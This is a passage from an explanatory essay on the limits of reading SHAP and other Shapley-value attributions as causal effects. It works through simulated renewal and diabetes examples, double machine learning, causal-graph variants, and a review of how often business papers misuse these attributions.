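More data helps with this problem. With a hundred times as many customers and the same total penalty, ad spend's coefficient in the linear example falls from 0.33 to 0.01. Dropping ad spend from the model would return the credit to usage and the last upgrade, but would leave the company with no estimate of advertising's effect. Adjusting for the two confounders can provide that estimate, if the method prevents regularisation from undoing the adjustment.

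Retraining a model with a different random seed can also reverse the ranking of two correlated features, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models. Averaging would give the subscription company a more stable ranking, but ad spend would probably still get some of the credit, because the same regularisation affects every model.

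Dillon and colleagues point out that the ad-spend result is more dangerous than the one about bugs because it looks reasonable. People expect advertising to increase renewals, so the company might discover its mistake only after paying for more ads.

### Sales calls and the interactions they cause

A sales call raises the chance of renewal in three ways. Inside the brackets of the equation, each call adds 0.005 directly, 0.015 because it counts as an interaction, and 0.018 because it increases product need. Multiplying the total of 0.038 by 7 gives about 0.27, which raises the odds of renewal by about 30%.

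The counts of sales calls and interactions are identical for 82% of customers. XGBoost gives most of the shared effect to interactions, so SHAP's attribution for sales calls is too small. Interactions are a mediator, so adjusting for them removes part of the effect the company wants to measure. More data would not help much, because even a perfect estimate of the direct effect would be only about an eighth of the total effect.

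Dillon and colleagues suggest dropping interactions from the model. This helps, but by their own equations it is not quite enough, because usage, discounts and bug reports all depend on product need, which the calls increase. A model with these features therefore still holds part of the calls' effect fixed. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) lists this as a mistake, because controlling for a consequence of a mediator partly controls for the mediator.

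Dillon and colleagues demonstrate the repair with a plot from a model whose only feature is sales calls. The plot agrees better with the true effect, which is possible because nothing in the simulation influences who gets a call. In a real company, salespeople would probably choose whom to phone, and a model with only this feature would then be confounded.

### Why the economy feature comes out right

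The simulation draws the state of the economy independently of everything else about the customer, so no variable, recorded or unrecorded, confounds the economy's effect on renewal. No other feature carries the same information, so regularisation cannot lead the model to use another feature in its place. The economy also affects renewal only directly, so none of its effect can be attributed to a mediator. Under these conditions, an ordinary predictive model trained on 10,000 customers gets the effect about right, and so does SHAP.

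An analyst can check some of this in the data. SHAP's bar chart can include a tree diagram that joins features early if they carry much the same information about the outcome. The economy feature joins the others only at the end, so it shares little of that information with them. But the diagram cannot show whether a feature is independent of product need, which is not in the dataset, so people who know the business have to judge that.

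Dillon and colleagues say that features this independent are uncommon unless the data contain an experiment. A real recession, for example, might also lead the company to offer larger discounts and cut its advertising. Some of the recession's effect would then pass through other features in the model, as some of the effect of sales calls does.

### Double machine learning

To estimate the effect of ad spend, Dillon and colleagues turn to double machine learning, a method set out by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. It uses flexible predictive models to adjust for confounders, in three steps:

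1. Predict ad spend from the possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from the actual figure. What remains is ad spend that the confounders cannot explain.
2. Predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract in the same way.
3. Fit a line through the two sets of remainders. Its slope is the estimated effect.

Writing D for ad spend, Y for renewal, and D̂ and Ŷ for the two predictions, the estimate is

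θ̂ = Σ (D − D̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (D − D̂)².

If ads cause renewals, customers who got more advertising than expected from their usage and last upgrade should also renew more often than expected from those features.

The method still works reasonably well when regularisation makes both predictions slightly wrong. An error in one prediction does little harm unless the other has a related error, so the bias depends on the product of the two errors. In the linear example above, suppose the analyst uses ridge regression with the same penalty for the first two steps. Each prediction then misses about 1% of the part that usage explains, and the product of these errors is about 0.0001. Dividing this by 0.01, the variance of the unexplained part of ad spend, gives an estimated effect of about 0.01, compared with 0.33 from the single ridge regression.

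Overfitting is a separate danger. If a model has partly memorised a customer's outcome, subtracting its prediction removes some of the variation that step 3 needs. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore fit the predictive models on one half of the data and calculate the remainders on the other half. They then swap the halves and average the two estimates, a procedure called cross-fitting.

Dillon and colleagues apply double machine learning to ad spend with the other seven features as controls. They find no evidence of an effect, with a p-value of 0.85, which is the correct conclusion. But a high p-value does not show that an effect is zero, and this dataset contains little information about ad spend's effect. In the simulation's code, usage and the last upgrade explain so much of the variation in ad spend that the remainder has a standard deviation of only about 0.015. Even with perfect predictions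 in the first two steps, the standard error would be about 0.3, so the company could not rule out that an extra unit of ad spend, roughly what it spends on a daily user, raises the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points.

The choice of predictive model can also affect the estimate. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) revisit a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job on an online platform. Different models, all reasonable choices for the first two steps, gave substantially different estimates. They recommend trying several models, and say the method is useful only once the analyst has defined the effect of interest and understands the assumptions that connect it to the data.

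### The same method fails for discounts

When Dillon and colleagues apply double machine learning to discounts, again with all the other features as controls, the estimated effect is large and negative, although the true effect is small and positive. The estimate is wrong because Step 1 can remove only the part of the discount that recorded features predict, and the rest still depends on product need.

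The size of this error depends on the numbers the developers chose. With the discount as the only feature, a linear model of the log odds would get the sign right if product need had less than a twentieth of the weight it has in their equation. A simulation can prove that a method fails under stated conditions and show why, but other evidence is needed to establish how often real companies meet those conditions.

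Advertising offers unusually good evidence because some advertisers run randomised experiments. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, collected 663 of these experiments from Facebook. They then re-estimated each campaign's effect as an advertiser without an experiment would have to, by comparing people who had seen the ads with eligible people who had not. They made this comparison using double machine learning with more than 5,000 features per user, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely each user was to respond.

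The estimates were much too high. In the median experiment, ads increased early outcomes such as page views by 29%, but the double machine learning estimate was 83%. For intermediate outcomes, such as putting a product in the shopping basket, the actual increase was 18% and the estimate was 58%. For final outcomes such as purchases, the increase was 5% and the estimate was 24%. An older method, which matches users who had a similar chance of seeing the ad, did worse, with estimates of 173%, 176% and 64%, respectively.

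Gordon and colleagues think the data were a bigger problem than the models. An automated auction decides which ad a user sees, using information that changes from moment to moment and that platforms typically do not store. In the renewal simulation, the company has recorded everything that determines ad spend apart from random noise. Facebook had not recorded everything that determined who saw an ad, even with thousands of features, so its case was closer to the discount example than to the ad-spend example.

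### Randomising the discount

The company could solve its problem with an experiment, without measuring product need. If it gave a random half of its 10,000 customers a 50% discount and the other half none, product need would be about the same in both groups. By the simulation's equations, the renewal rate would be about 3 percentage points higher in the discounted group, with a standard error of just under 1 point, so the company would probably detect the benefit.

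If a company cannot assign the discount itself, it may be able to randomise something that influences the discount, called an instrumental variable. Dillon and colleagues give the example of emailing a random group of customers to encourage them to try a product feature. If randomly chosen customers got a coupon that raised their average discount by 10 points, and their renewal rate was 0.6 points higher, the estimated effect would be 0.06 points of renewal per point of discount. This estimate is valid only if the coupon affects renewal through the discount alone. If the coupon also reminded people that their subscription was about to expire, the estimate would be too high.

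A regression discontinuity design uses an existing cut-off. If customers who bring in more than $5,000 a month qualify for a discount, those just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it, and a jump in renewals at that point can be attributed to the discount. The estimate applies only to customers near the cut-off, and it fails if customers can arrange to qualify. Dillon and colleagues also mention comparing groups that receive a treatment at different times. Each of these designs requires some event that changed the discount for reasons unrelated to product need, and a standard customer database may not contain one.

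### When in doubt, control?

Analysts often do not know whether a redundant feature is a confounder or a mediator, and SHAP's redundancy diagram does not show which it is. The diagram links ad spend with usage, a confounder that the analyst should control for, and sales calls with interactions, a mediator that the analyst should leave out.

For such cases, Dillon and colleagues suggest that controlling for a feature is generally the safer option. Controlling unnecessarily tends to hide or split up a real effect, while failing to control for a confounder tends to produce an effect that does not exist. Their rule assumes that missing a real effect does less harm than believing in a false one. That may be true for ad spend, but a company that controlled for interactions, saw a tiny effect of sales calls and laid off its sales team would lose renewals.

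The rule has some support when the features were fixed before the treatment. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculate that the bias from controlling for a collider of this kind is usually small compared with the bias from omitting a confounder, except when the correlations are very strong.

Double machine learning is much less reliable when it controls for a feature that the treatment influences, particularly if that feature also shares a hidden cause with the outcome. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* (Hünermund, Louw and Caspi, 2021) simulated this with 1,000 observations and 100 possible controls. A version of the method that selects controls automatically underestimated the effect by 13% when one of the 100 possible controls was of this kind, and by 53% when ten were. The method is likely to select such controls because they correlate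 strongly with the treatment.

Unnecessary controls can also make an estimated effect larger. Hünermund and colleagues also estimated the gap between men's and women's wages in six waves of an American survey. An earlier study had left out marital status because it probably depends on women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues included it in double machine learning, the estimated gap was on average 10.6% larger than in an ordinary regression without it. They suspect that unrecorded factors influence both marriage and wages.

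Even a feature that precedes the treatment can be a bad control. In the simulation, discounts depend partly on product need and partly on chance. Suppose the chance part came from a coupon lottery and the company had recorded the results. An analyst who controlled for the lottery would remove the harmless random variation in discounts and keep only the part that product need explains. In a linear model with no other controls, this would roughly triple the bias, a problem Cinelli and colleagues call bias amplification. The lottery results would be very useful to the company as an instrumental variable instead.

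## A worked diabetes example and Shapley values that use a causal graph

A model can also make a harmless feature look protective. Martin and Haufe's *cc-Shapley* describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, although the doctor had asked them to fast. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. When a model predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrate, the attributions for a large breakfast are negative, as if eating it prevented the disease.

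A large breakfast can also cause a high glucose reading. A hundred grams of carbohydrate raise glucose by 40, as much as diabetes does, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast than after a small one. Glucose is a collider, like the car that would not start, because both carbohydrate and diabetes affect it. Carbohydrate intake therefore helps the model predict diabetes only when the glucose reading is also known.

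A simplified version shows how large the misleading score is. Let C be carbohydrate, G glucose and D diabetes, treated as a matter of degree and not as yes or no. All three are measured from their averages, and

G = C + D + noise,

where C, D and the noise are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Subtracting C from G leaves D plus noise in equal parts, so the best prediction of D is (G − C)/2.

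The model should use carbohydrate, because glucose alone explains a third of the variation in D and the two features together explain half. Statisticians call a feature like C a suppressor, which does not predict the outcome by itself but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Martin and Haufe treat suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

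### Three value functions, three scores for breakfast

Take a patient with C = 2 and G = 2. Breakfast fully accounts for the glucose reading, so the model predicts 0, the average. The attributions of the two features must therefore cancel, but their size depends on how the value function fills in a feature that is not yet known:

- The marginal value function draws it from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are.
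- The conditional value function draws it from cases that share the known features' values.
- The causal value function gives it the values it would take if someone set the known features in the world.

| Value function | Prediction with only C known | Prediction with only G known | Prediction with both known | Attribution of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Conditional | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
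| Causal | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |

With only C known, the marginal value function leaves average glucose at 0, so the prediction is (0 − 2)/2 = −1. The conditional and causal value functions account for a breakfast of 2 raising average glucose to 2, so the prediction is 0. With only G known, the conditional value function averages over patients whose glucose is 2. Their average carbohydrate is 2/3, because C, D and the noise contribute equally to a high reading, so the prediction is (2 − 2/3)/2 = 2/3. The causal value function gives the average prediction if glucose were raised to 2 directly, perhaps with a drip. That would not change what patients ate, so average carbohydrate stays at 0 and the prediction is 1.

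The attribution of C is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

- Marginal: ½ × [(−1 − 0) + (0 − 1)] = −1
- Conditional: ½ × [(0 − 0) + (0 − 2/3)] = −1/3
- Causal: ½ × [(0 − 0) + (0 − 1)] = −1/2

C has no effect on D, but none of the three value functions gives it an attribution of zero. Even the causal one is based on what the model would predict after an intervention, not on what would happen to the patient's diabetes, and the model's formula subtracts carbohydrate.

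A real cause can get the wrong sign in the same way. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, the patient has fasted and the model uses glucose, long-term average blood sugar and BMI (weight relative to height). High BMI makes diabetes more likely in this simulation, but its Shapley values are negative because high BMI also raises blood sugar and so can explain the readings without diabetes.

### A bystander that outranks the causes

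Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, use small networks of variables to prove that global importance summaries have a related problem. They use the Shapley rule to divide a model's accuracy among its features. In one network, the outcome T is the sum of three independent causes, A, B and C, plus noise. Another variable, S, is the sum of the same three causes plus separate noise, and S and T don't affect each other.

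A linear model with all four features explains 75% of the variation in T. Of this 0.75, the Shapley rule assigns 0.255 to S and 0.165 to each true cause. But the model would still explain 75% without S. S ranks first because it summarizes the three causes well when the model does not yet include them, and the Shapley average includes many such cases.

The separate terms are more informative than their average. Ma and Tourani show that a feature directly linked to the outcome, as a cause or effect, improves the prediction whichever other features are already known, provided the data include every relevant variable and no effects happen to cancel. A single term of zero therefore rules out a direct link. In the diabetes example, adding carbohydrate first does not improve accuracy, while adding it after glucose improves accuracy by 1/6. An analyst could conclude from the zero term that carbohydrate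 has no direct link to diabetes, which the average of 1/12 does not show.

### What "interventional" SHAP intervenes on

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined its values with the conditional value function. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so the software used marginal averages, which equal the conditional ones when features are independent. In 2019 Kjersti Aas and two colleagues published a better approximation to the conditional averages. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected that the marginal averages were already the right ones to use.

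Their best argument uses a model that has two inputs and ignores the second. In the data, the two inputs always match and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Conditional SHAP attributes half of this difference to the ignored input, while marginal SHAP attributes none of it to that input. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden feature therefore needs marginal SHAP.

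Janzing and colleagues also give the marginal version a causal justification. They distinguish a real person's feature from the number entered into the model. Changing one entry leaves the others unchanged, so applying Pearl's do-operator to the entries gives exactly the marginal value function. They state that this effect is on the model's output, and note that in the real world the outcome may cause the features, as diabetes affects glucose.

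Their numerical tests add little to this argument because they use linear models and define a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal SHAP gives that same value for any linear model, so it was certain to perform best.

Those who prefer conditional averages object that marginal averages feed the model impossible cases. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data, where filling in features at random can produce a husband who has never married. The training data contain no such person, so the model's output for him may be arbitrary. Conditional attributions also do not depend on which of two features the model happens to use when the two are always equal. A model that uses only the first makes the same predictions as one that uses only the second, and both get the same conditional attributions,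 but their marginal attributions differ completely.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. That is a reasonable answer to the question of how to describe a model, but neither score in the diabetes example measures the effect of giving a patient a different breakfast. The marginal score of −1 means that entering 2 instead of 0 for carbohydrate lowers the model's output by 1. The conditional score of −1/3 describes how the expected prediction changes as an observer learns what the patient ate.

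SHAP's software for tree models adopted the marginal version under the name "interventional". Readers who know Pearl's work will expect this to mean an intervention in the world, and the notation allows both meanings. The expression E[f(X) | do(X = x)] can stand for the marginal value function, if the do-operator applies to the model's entries, or for the causal one, if it applies to the patient. For the same breakfast, the first reading gives −1 and the second gives −1/2. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, called their own method "causal" because "interventional" already had the other meaning.

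Specialists mix up the labels too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the work of Aas and of Frye as interventional, though both condition on observed data. It lists an earlier paper by Anupam Datta and colleagues as observational, though Janzing and colleagues cite that paper in support of the marginal version. "Marginal" and "conditional" would be safer names, since neither suggests an intervention.

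### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

Sometimes changing a model's input and changing the world do give the same answer, as in the match that Zhao and Hastie found between the partial dependence plot and Pearl's adjustment formula. With X for the feature of interest, W for all the other features and f for the fitted model, the two formulas are

PD(x) = E[ f(x, W) ]

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[ E[Y | X = x, W] ],

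where the outer averages run over W. The plot shows the effect if f(x, w) is the true average outcome for cases with those values and W meets the back-door criterion, so that it blocks all confounding and contains nothing that X causes.

The plot for carbohydrate in the diabetes example is a line with slope −1/2, although the effect is zero. The condition fails because glucose is in W and carbohydrate raises glucose. The plot for glucose has slope +1/2, which is also wrong as an effect, because diabetes raises glucose and not the other way round. No choice of other features can block the path from diabetes to glucose. In the drug example with severity recorded, the plot for the dose has the correct slope of −0.5.

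The model's accuracy matters as much as the graph. Ad spend in the subscription simulation met the criterion, but the regularised model still assigned it undue importance. High overall accuracy is not enough either, because the formula averages over every combination of x and W. If doctors never give high doses to mildly ill patients, for example, the plot relies on predictions for cases that are not in the data.

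The result matters for SHAP because the marginal value function with one feature known is the height of that feature's partial dependence plot. In a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is this height minus the average prediction, so if the feature meets the condition, its attribution is the effect of moving it from its average to its current value. When features interact, the Shapley average also uses predictions for larger sets of known features. For the average to have a causal meaning in general, all of those sets must meet the condition, which is impossible if any feature in the model influences another.

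### Telling the method which features come first

Frye and colleagues keep the conditional value function but use only the feature orderings in which known causes come before their effects. The resulting asymmetric Shapley values still explain the prediction, and the user can supply whatever part of the causal order they know.

In the diabetes example, the only permitted order is carbohydrate, then glucose. Breakfast alone gives no information about diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero. Glucose also gets zero for this patient, because a reading of 2 is exactly what a doctor would expect after a breakfast of 2.

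Frye and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, and accounted for about 3% of the model's accuracy. The network predicted income partly from marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, all of which are associated with sex. The higher score measures how much sex helps predict income before the later features are known, and it would be a causal effect only if nothing else linked sex and income in the data.

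Restricting the orders makes the scores sensitive to what the user assumes. For example, consider a light with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently, and the light is on, each switch has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. Heskes and colleagues point out that if the user states that the first switch comes before the second, even though the first has no influence on the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first switch and 1/2 for the second.

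Their own method, causal Shapley values, keeps every ordering and uses the causal value function instead. It also explains the prediction. The user must supply a partial causal order and, for correlated features that the order does not separate, say whether they share a hidden cause or influence each other. This matters because intervening on one feature changes the other only if they influence each other. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric and causal Shapley values and takes this information as input.

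Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on two days in the bicycle-hire data from Washington. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal SHAP explains both days in the same way, mostly by temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values attribute most of the prediction to the season. Causal Shapley values divide it between season and temperature, and explain the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues consider this the most natural explanation and cite psychological theories of how people judge causes, but they did not test it on users. The example also has no known correct answer for checking the scores.

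### Explaining the outcome instead

Causal Shapley values do not solve the breakfast problem. Martin and Haufe calculated them for their original example and again found negative scores for carbohydrate. A model's output is always an effect of its inputs, even when the real outcome is a cause of them.

In 2022, Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley, an alternative that replaces the prediction in the value function with the real outcome. It gives both carbohydrate and glucose a score of zero, which is correct because neither causes diabetes. But these scores don't help a researcher who wants to know which measurements are useful for diagnosing diabetes.

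Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley for that researcher. The "cc" stands for causal context. For each feature, the method takes the average over sets S of other features of

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

cc-Shapley observes the feature of interest but sets the context features by intervention. Setting glucose to 2 breaks its link with breakfast and with diabetes, so carbohydrate no longer explains the reading and its score is zero. Glucose gets 2/3 when it comes first and 0 once carbohydrate is set to 2, an average of 1/3. The scores add up to 1/3 even though the prediction equals the average, because cc-Shapley does not require attributions to sum to the difference between the prediction and the average.

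Scoring each feature by what it predicts alone would be a simpler way to give carbohydrate a score of zero. Martin and Haufe reject this method because some features are informative only in combination, like the two switches of the landing light.

They tested their method on 3,000 randomly generated linear networks, each with eight features and an outcome. For one feature, they compared the regression coefficient before and after adding a second feature to the model. When the second feature was mainly a collider, ordinary adjustment usually changed the coefficient a lot, but the cc-Shapley version left it in place. They also predicted the level of one protein in cells from measurements of seven others, using a published causal graph. Two proteins, PKC and P38, had partly or mostly negative Shapley values, but PKC on its own had a slightly positive association with the outcome, which cc-Shapley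 kept. This shows that the method removed a distortion, but they compared its result only with the one-feature association and not with an experiment on the proteins, so they did not show that it found a causal effect.

Even with a perfect graph, cc-Shapley values are not causal effects. The method retains the non-causal associations of the feature of interest, so glucose scores 1/3 for a disease it does not cause. In the drug example with severity recorded, retaining them gives the wrong sign. The table applies each method to the patient in that example who has a dose of 2 and a severity of 1. Raising this patient's dose from 0 to 2 lowered the risk score by 1.

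| Method | What it explains | Carbohydrate (effect: 0) | Drug dose (effect: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Prediction | −1 | −1 |
| Conditional SHAP | Prediction | −1/3 | +1/4 |
| Asymmetric | Prediction | 0 | −1/2 |
| Causal | Prediction | −1/2 | −3/4 |
| do-Shapley | Outcome | 0 | −3/4 |
| cc-Shapley | Outcome | 0 | +1/4 |

Conditional SHAP and cc-Shapley give the dose a positive score because a high dose is a sign of severe illness when nothing else is known. This adds a point when the dose comes first, while the drug's benefit subtracts only half a point when the dose comes second. Causal Shapley and do-Shapley get the sign right but give −3/4 instead of −1. In half of the orderings, severity is already set to 1, so they compare the dose of 2 with the dose of 1 that such a patient would usually get. Marginal SHAP gives the dose exactly the right score, but its score for breakfast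 has the largest error of all the methods.

### Learning the graph from data

The methods above need a person to supply causal knowledge. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to learn it from the data. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes each link that statistical tests suggest is unnecessary. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. The IDA algorithm estimates the strength of each link. Causal SHAP calculates Shapley values with a causal value function, multiplies each by the feature's share of the estimated total effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction gap. The final values therefore explain the prediction, although their weights come from estimated effects on the outcome.

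In one simulation, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, which is harmless. Kernel SHAP, a standard marginal version, gives coffee an average score of 1.95. Causal SHAP gives it 0 by design, because it assigns zero weight to any feature with no path to the outcome in the learned graph. Ng and colleagues also compare each method's scores for smoking and stress with a "ground truth". The typical error, recalculated from their published scores, is about 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 0.90 for the next best method. But they obtained the ground truth by applying ordinary SHAP to a model without coffee, not from the effects in the simulation's equations.

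The weighting can also distort correct scores. Suppose a linear model has two independent causes with coefficients 2 and 1, and both are one unit above average. Marginal SHAP gives them 2 and 1, which are their true effects. Causal SHAP multiplies these by 2/3 and 1/3 and rescales the total to 3, which counts the strength of each cause twice and gives 2.4 and 0.6. In the diabetes example, Causal SHAP gives no scores if it learns the right graph, because neither feature affects the outcome and every weight is zero divided by zero.

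Ng and colleagues tested each method on real medical data by adding features to a model one at a time, starting with those the method ranked highest, and measuring how well the model predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, the average AUC was 0.859 with both Causal SHAP's ranking and that of a conditional version of SHAP. For colorectal cancer, it was 0.627 with Causal SHAP and 0.626 with Kernel SHAP. Each method's results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences mean little. The test also favors rankings that put predictive features first, whether or not those features are causes. This comparison is a good example of why Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers should not benchmark methods against each other unless the methods target the same notion of relevance.

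### Dividing up the effect of several actions

The Causal Attribution Score in *CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) starts from actions instead of features. The user lists the actions, such as a training course and a cash bonus for job seekers, and states what each would change. The method estimates the average outcome under every combination of actions for people with given characteristics. It then uses the Shapley rule to divide the joint effect among the actions, and converts the results into shares that add up to one. The score explains the effect of an intervention on the real outcome and does not need a predictive model's output.

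The score requires identification assumptions strong enough to estimate the effect of each combination. The actions must be well defined. Within each group of people who share the same recorded characteristics, every combination must occur, and no unrecorded difference may affect both treatment and outcome. The user must also state whether one person's treatment can affect another's outcome.

Georgiades and Varnava ran eight simulations of 2,200 people each, with three actions and therefore eight possible combinations of actions. The method's average error in an action's share was 0.107, compared with 0.173 when they estimated each action's effect separately and 0.213 when they gave everyone the population's average effects. The method identified the most important action for 80% of people, compared with 78% and 76% for the two alternatives. It did better than separate estimation only when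 the actions changed one another's effects.

Shares are a poor guide to choosing an action because they drop the sign of each effect. If one action raises income by $1,000 and another lowers it by $1,000, each gets a share of one half, so Georgiades and Varnava tell users to keep the signed effects when choosing an action. Shares are also undefined when every contribution is zero. This would happen with a change of breakfast in the diabetes example, where zero would be the correct contribution.

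They also apply SHAP to a model of how a programme's effect varies between people, and call the result Feature-CAS. In data from a Pennsylvania experiment with bonuses for unemployed people who found work, having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting the length of unemployment but 2nd for explaining differences in the bonus's effect. The two rankings measure different things, and neither can be checked against a known right answer. The underlying estimates are also unstable. In a second dataset, the estimated effect of eligibility for a retirement savings plan on one typical person's assets averaged $7,218 over five runs, with a standard deviation of $1,821. Feature-CAS can also be misread as causal, since a high score for dependants does not mean that having another child would change the bonus's effect.

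### Who knows the graph?

The most common objection to these methods is that the causal graph is usually unknown, and their developers largely agree. Frye and colleagues call full causal knowledge exceedingly rare in machine learning, where datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features. Heskes and colleagues consider a complete causal model hardly realistic in practice. Both therefore ask only for a partial causal order of the features. Some of that order is easy to supply, such as age coming before education, but a patient's blood pressure, weight and sleep are harder to order.

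Putting the features in the wrong order can give a worse score than using no causal knowledge. If the user of asymmetric Shapley values puts glucose before carbohydrate, the score for the breakfast of 2 changes from 0 to −2/3, whereas conditional SHAP, which uses no causal knowledge, gives −1/3. The user could not detect the mistake from the feature data alone. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal arrangements of two features that produce identical feature data, and their method gives the features different scores depending on which arrangement the user chooses.

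Algorithms can sometimes recover more of the graph, but only under assumptions that the data cannot fully test. For their 3,000 networks, Martin and Haufe used an algorithm that works when all relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, as was the case in their simulation. The PC algorithm in Causal SHAP assumes that no hidden variable influences the data. That assumption would rule out the original drug example and the discounts in the subscription simulation.

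Someone who does know the graph may not need a Shapley value. In the diabetes example, the graph contains no path from carbohydrate to diabetes, so the analyst knows without fitting a model that breakfast has no effect. In the drug example, the graph shows that the analyst should adjust for severity, and an ordinary regression then gives the drug's effect per unit of dose, which a doctor can use. The Shapley rule is useful when someone has to divide the joint effect of several causes, but a doctor choosing one patient's dose doesn't need to do that.

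## How often published studies read attributions as effects

The causal methods described above require users to state assumptions about the world. Business researchers often skip that step and draw conclusions about customers or markets directly from ordinary attributions. To estimate how often this happens, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) examined 181 papers that explain a predictive model with SHAP or LIME, another attribution method. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, they judged that 42.5% of these papers drew conclusions about the data that the explanations could not support. That figure comes from a revised version of the review, which covers papers up to January 2026.

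LIME runs the model on many altered copies of one case and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

### What the review counted

Wang and colleagues collected the papers in two rounds. They first searched a large database of journal articles for business papers that mention SHAP or LIME and found more than a thousand. They added working papers because business journals are slow to publish, then went through the combined set until they had 150 papers that made substantial use of either method. In the second round, they searched the field's leading journals, as defined by three standard lists, and found 56 such papers. Removing duplicates left 181.

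The rate was 16.1% in the leading journals (9 of 56 papers) and 42.5% in the whole sample (77 of 181), which implies a rate of 54% among the remaining papers (68 of 125). The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of journals. Wang and colleagues don't say that they drew the first 150 papers at random, so I would not treat any of these rates as an estimate for business research in general.

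Human coders sorted the papers into proper, ambiguous and controversial uses. The language model GPT-5.2 also reviewed each paper, and the researchers reread any paper on which the coders and GPT-5.2 disagreed. In GPT-5.2's review, a paper counted as misuse only if it did not warn that the explanations apply only to the model being explained, made claims about the real outcome, based managerial advice on the explanations, and received a severity score of 4. The printed instructions define only three levels of severity, so another team could not repeat this step exactly.

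The review gives typical wordings, with the outcome left blank. In one, a positive SHAP value means a variable "has a facilitative effect on" the outcome. In another, feature rankings "provide policymakers with evidence for strategies to improve" it. A third recommends choosing features with positive average SHAP values "because they have positive effects". That advice would fail even if the model had learned every effect correctly, because in a linear model a feature's attributions average zero over the dataset whatever its effect.

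These counts include claims that are not explicitly causal. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that the review was not about causality, and that "X is associated with higher Y" is misuse if Y is the real outcome. Such a statement can be true, and an analyst can check it in the data without an experiment. In the drug example, higher doses are in fact associated with higher risk. The requirement for managerial advice brings the count closer to causal claims, because a manager who changes X based on a SHAP score usually expects Y to change. But some advice, such as calling the customers most likely to leave, needs only prediction.

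### Direction and strength alignment

Wang and colleagues simulated data from known equations to test how far attributions can support the two kinds of statement they had found in the papers. About 75% of the papers interpreted the direction of a feature's influence, and 98% interpreted its strength.

Direction alignment measures whether an attribution moves the right way. Take one row of the data, change feature j by an amount δ, and leave the other features alone. Then compare the change in j's attribution with the change in the true outcome, calculated from the equation. The two agree if they have the same sign or, where the true change is negligible, if the attribution barely moves. The score is the share of agreements,

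direction alignment(j) = [ 1 / (|S| × |Δ|) ] × Σ I(i, j, δ),

where the sum runs over all rows i in the test set S and all changes δ in the set Δ, and I is 1 for an agreement and 0 otherwise. For SHAP, the changes were one, two and three standard deviations in each direction.

Strength alignment compares two rankings of the features by average absolute SHAP value. One ranking comes from the fitted model and the other from applying SHAP to the true equation. With d features, the score is Spearman's rank correlation,

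strength alignment = 1 − 6 × Σ (difference in ranks)² / [ d(d² − 1) ],

which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. This benchmark treats SHAP's own notion of importance as the truth. A powerful cause that hardly varies would come near the bottom of both rankings, and the score would count that as a success. The simulated features all have the same spread, so the problem does not arise here, but it would in most real data.

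There were 81 datasets of 5,000 rows, one for every combination of four settings:

- 10, 20 or 30 features
- a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1 between one pair of features
- 0, 5 or 10 squared terms in the equation
- 0, 5 or 10 products of two features

Wang and colleagues drew the coefficients at random between −1 and 1. For each dataset they chose the most accurate model from several families, including XGBoost, random forests and neural networks.

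These conditions favor SHAP because the recorded features cause the outcome and there is no hidden confounder like product need in the renewal simulation. Average alignment was therefore high, and SHAP did better than LIME. But alignment was much lower on a minority of datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5. LIME's direction alignment fell to about the same level, which for direction is no better than guessing. A researcher who has one real dataset and doesn't know the true equation cannot directly tell whether alignment is low for that dataset.

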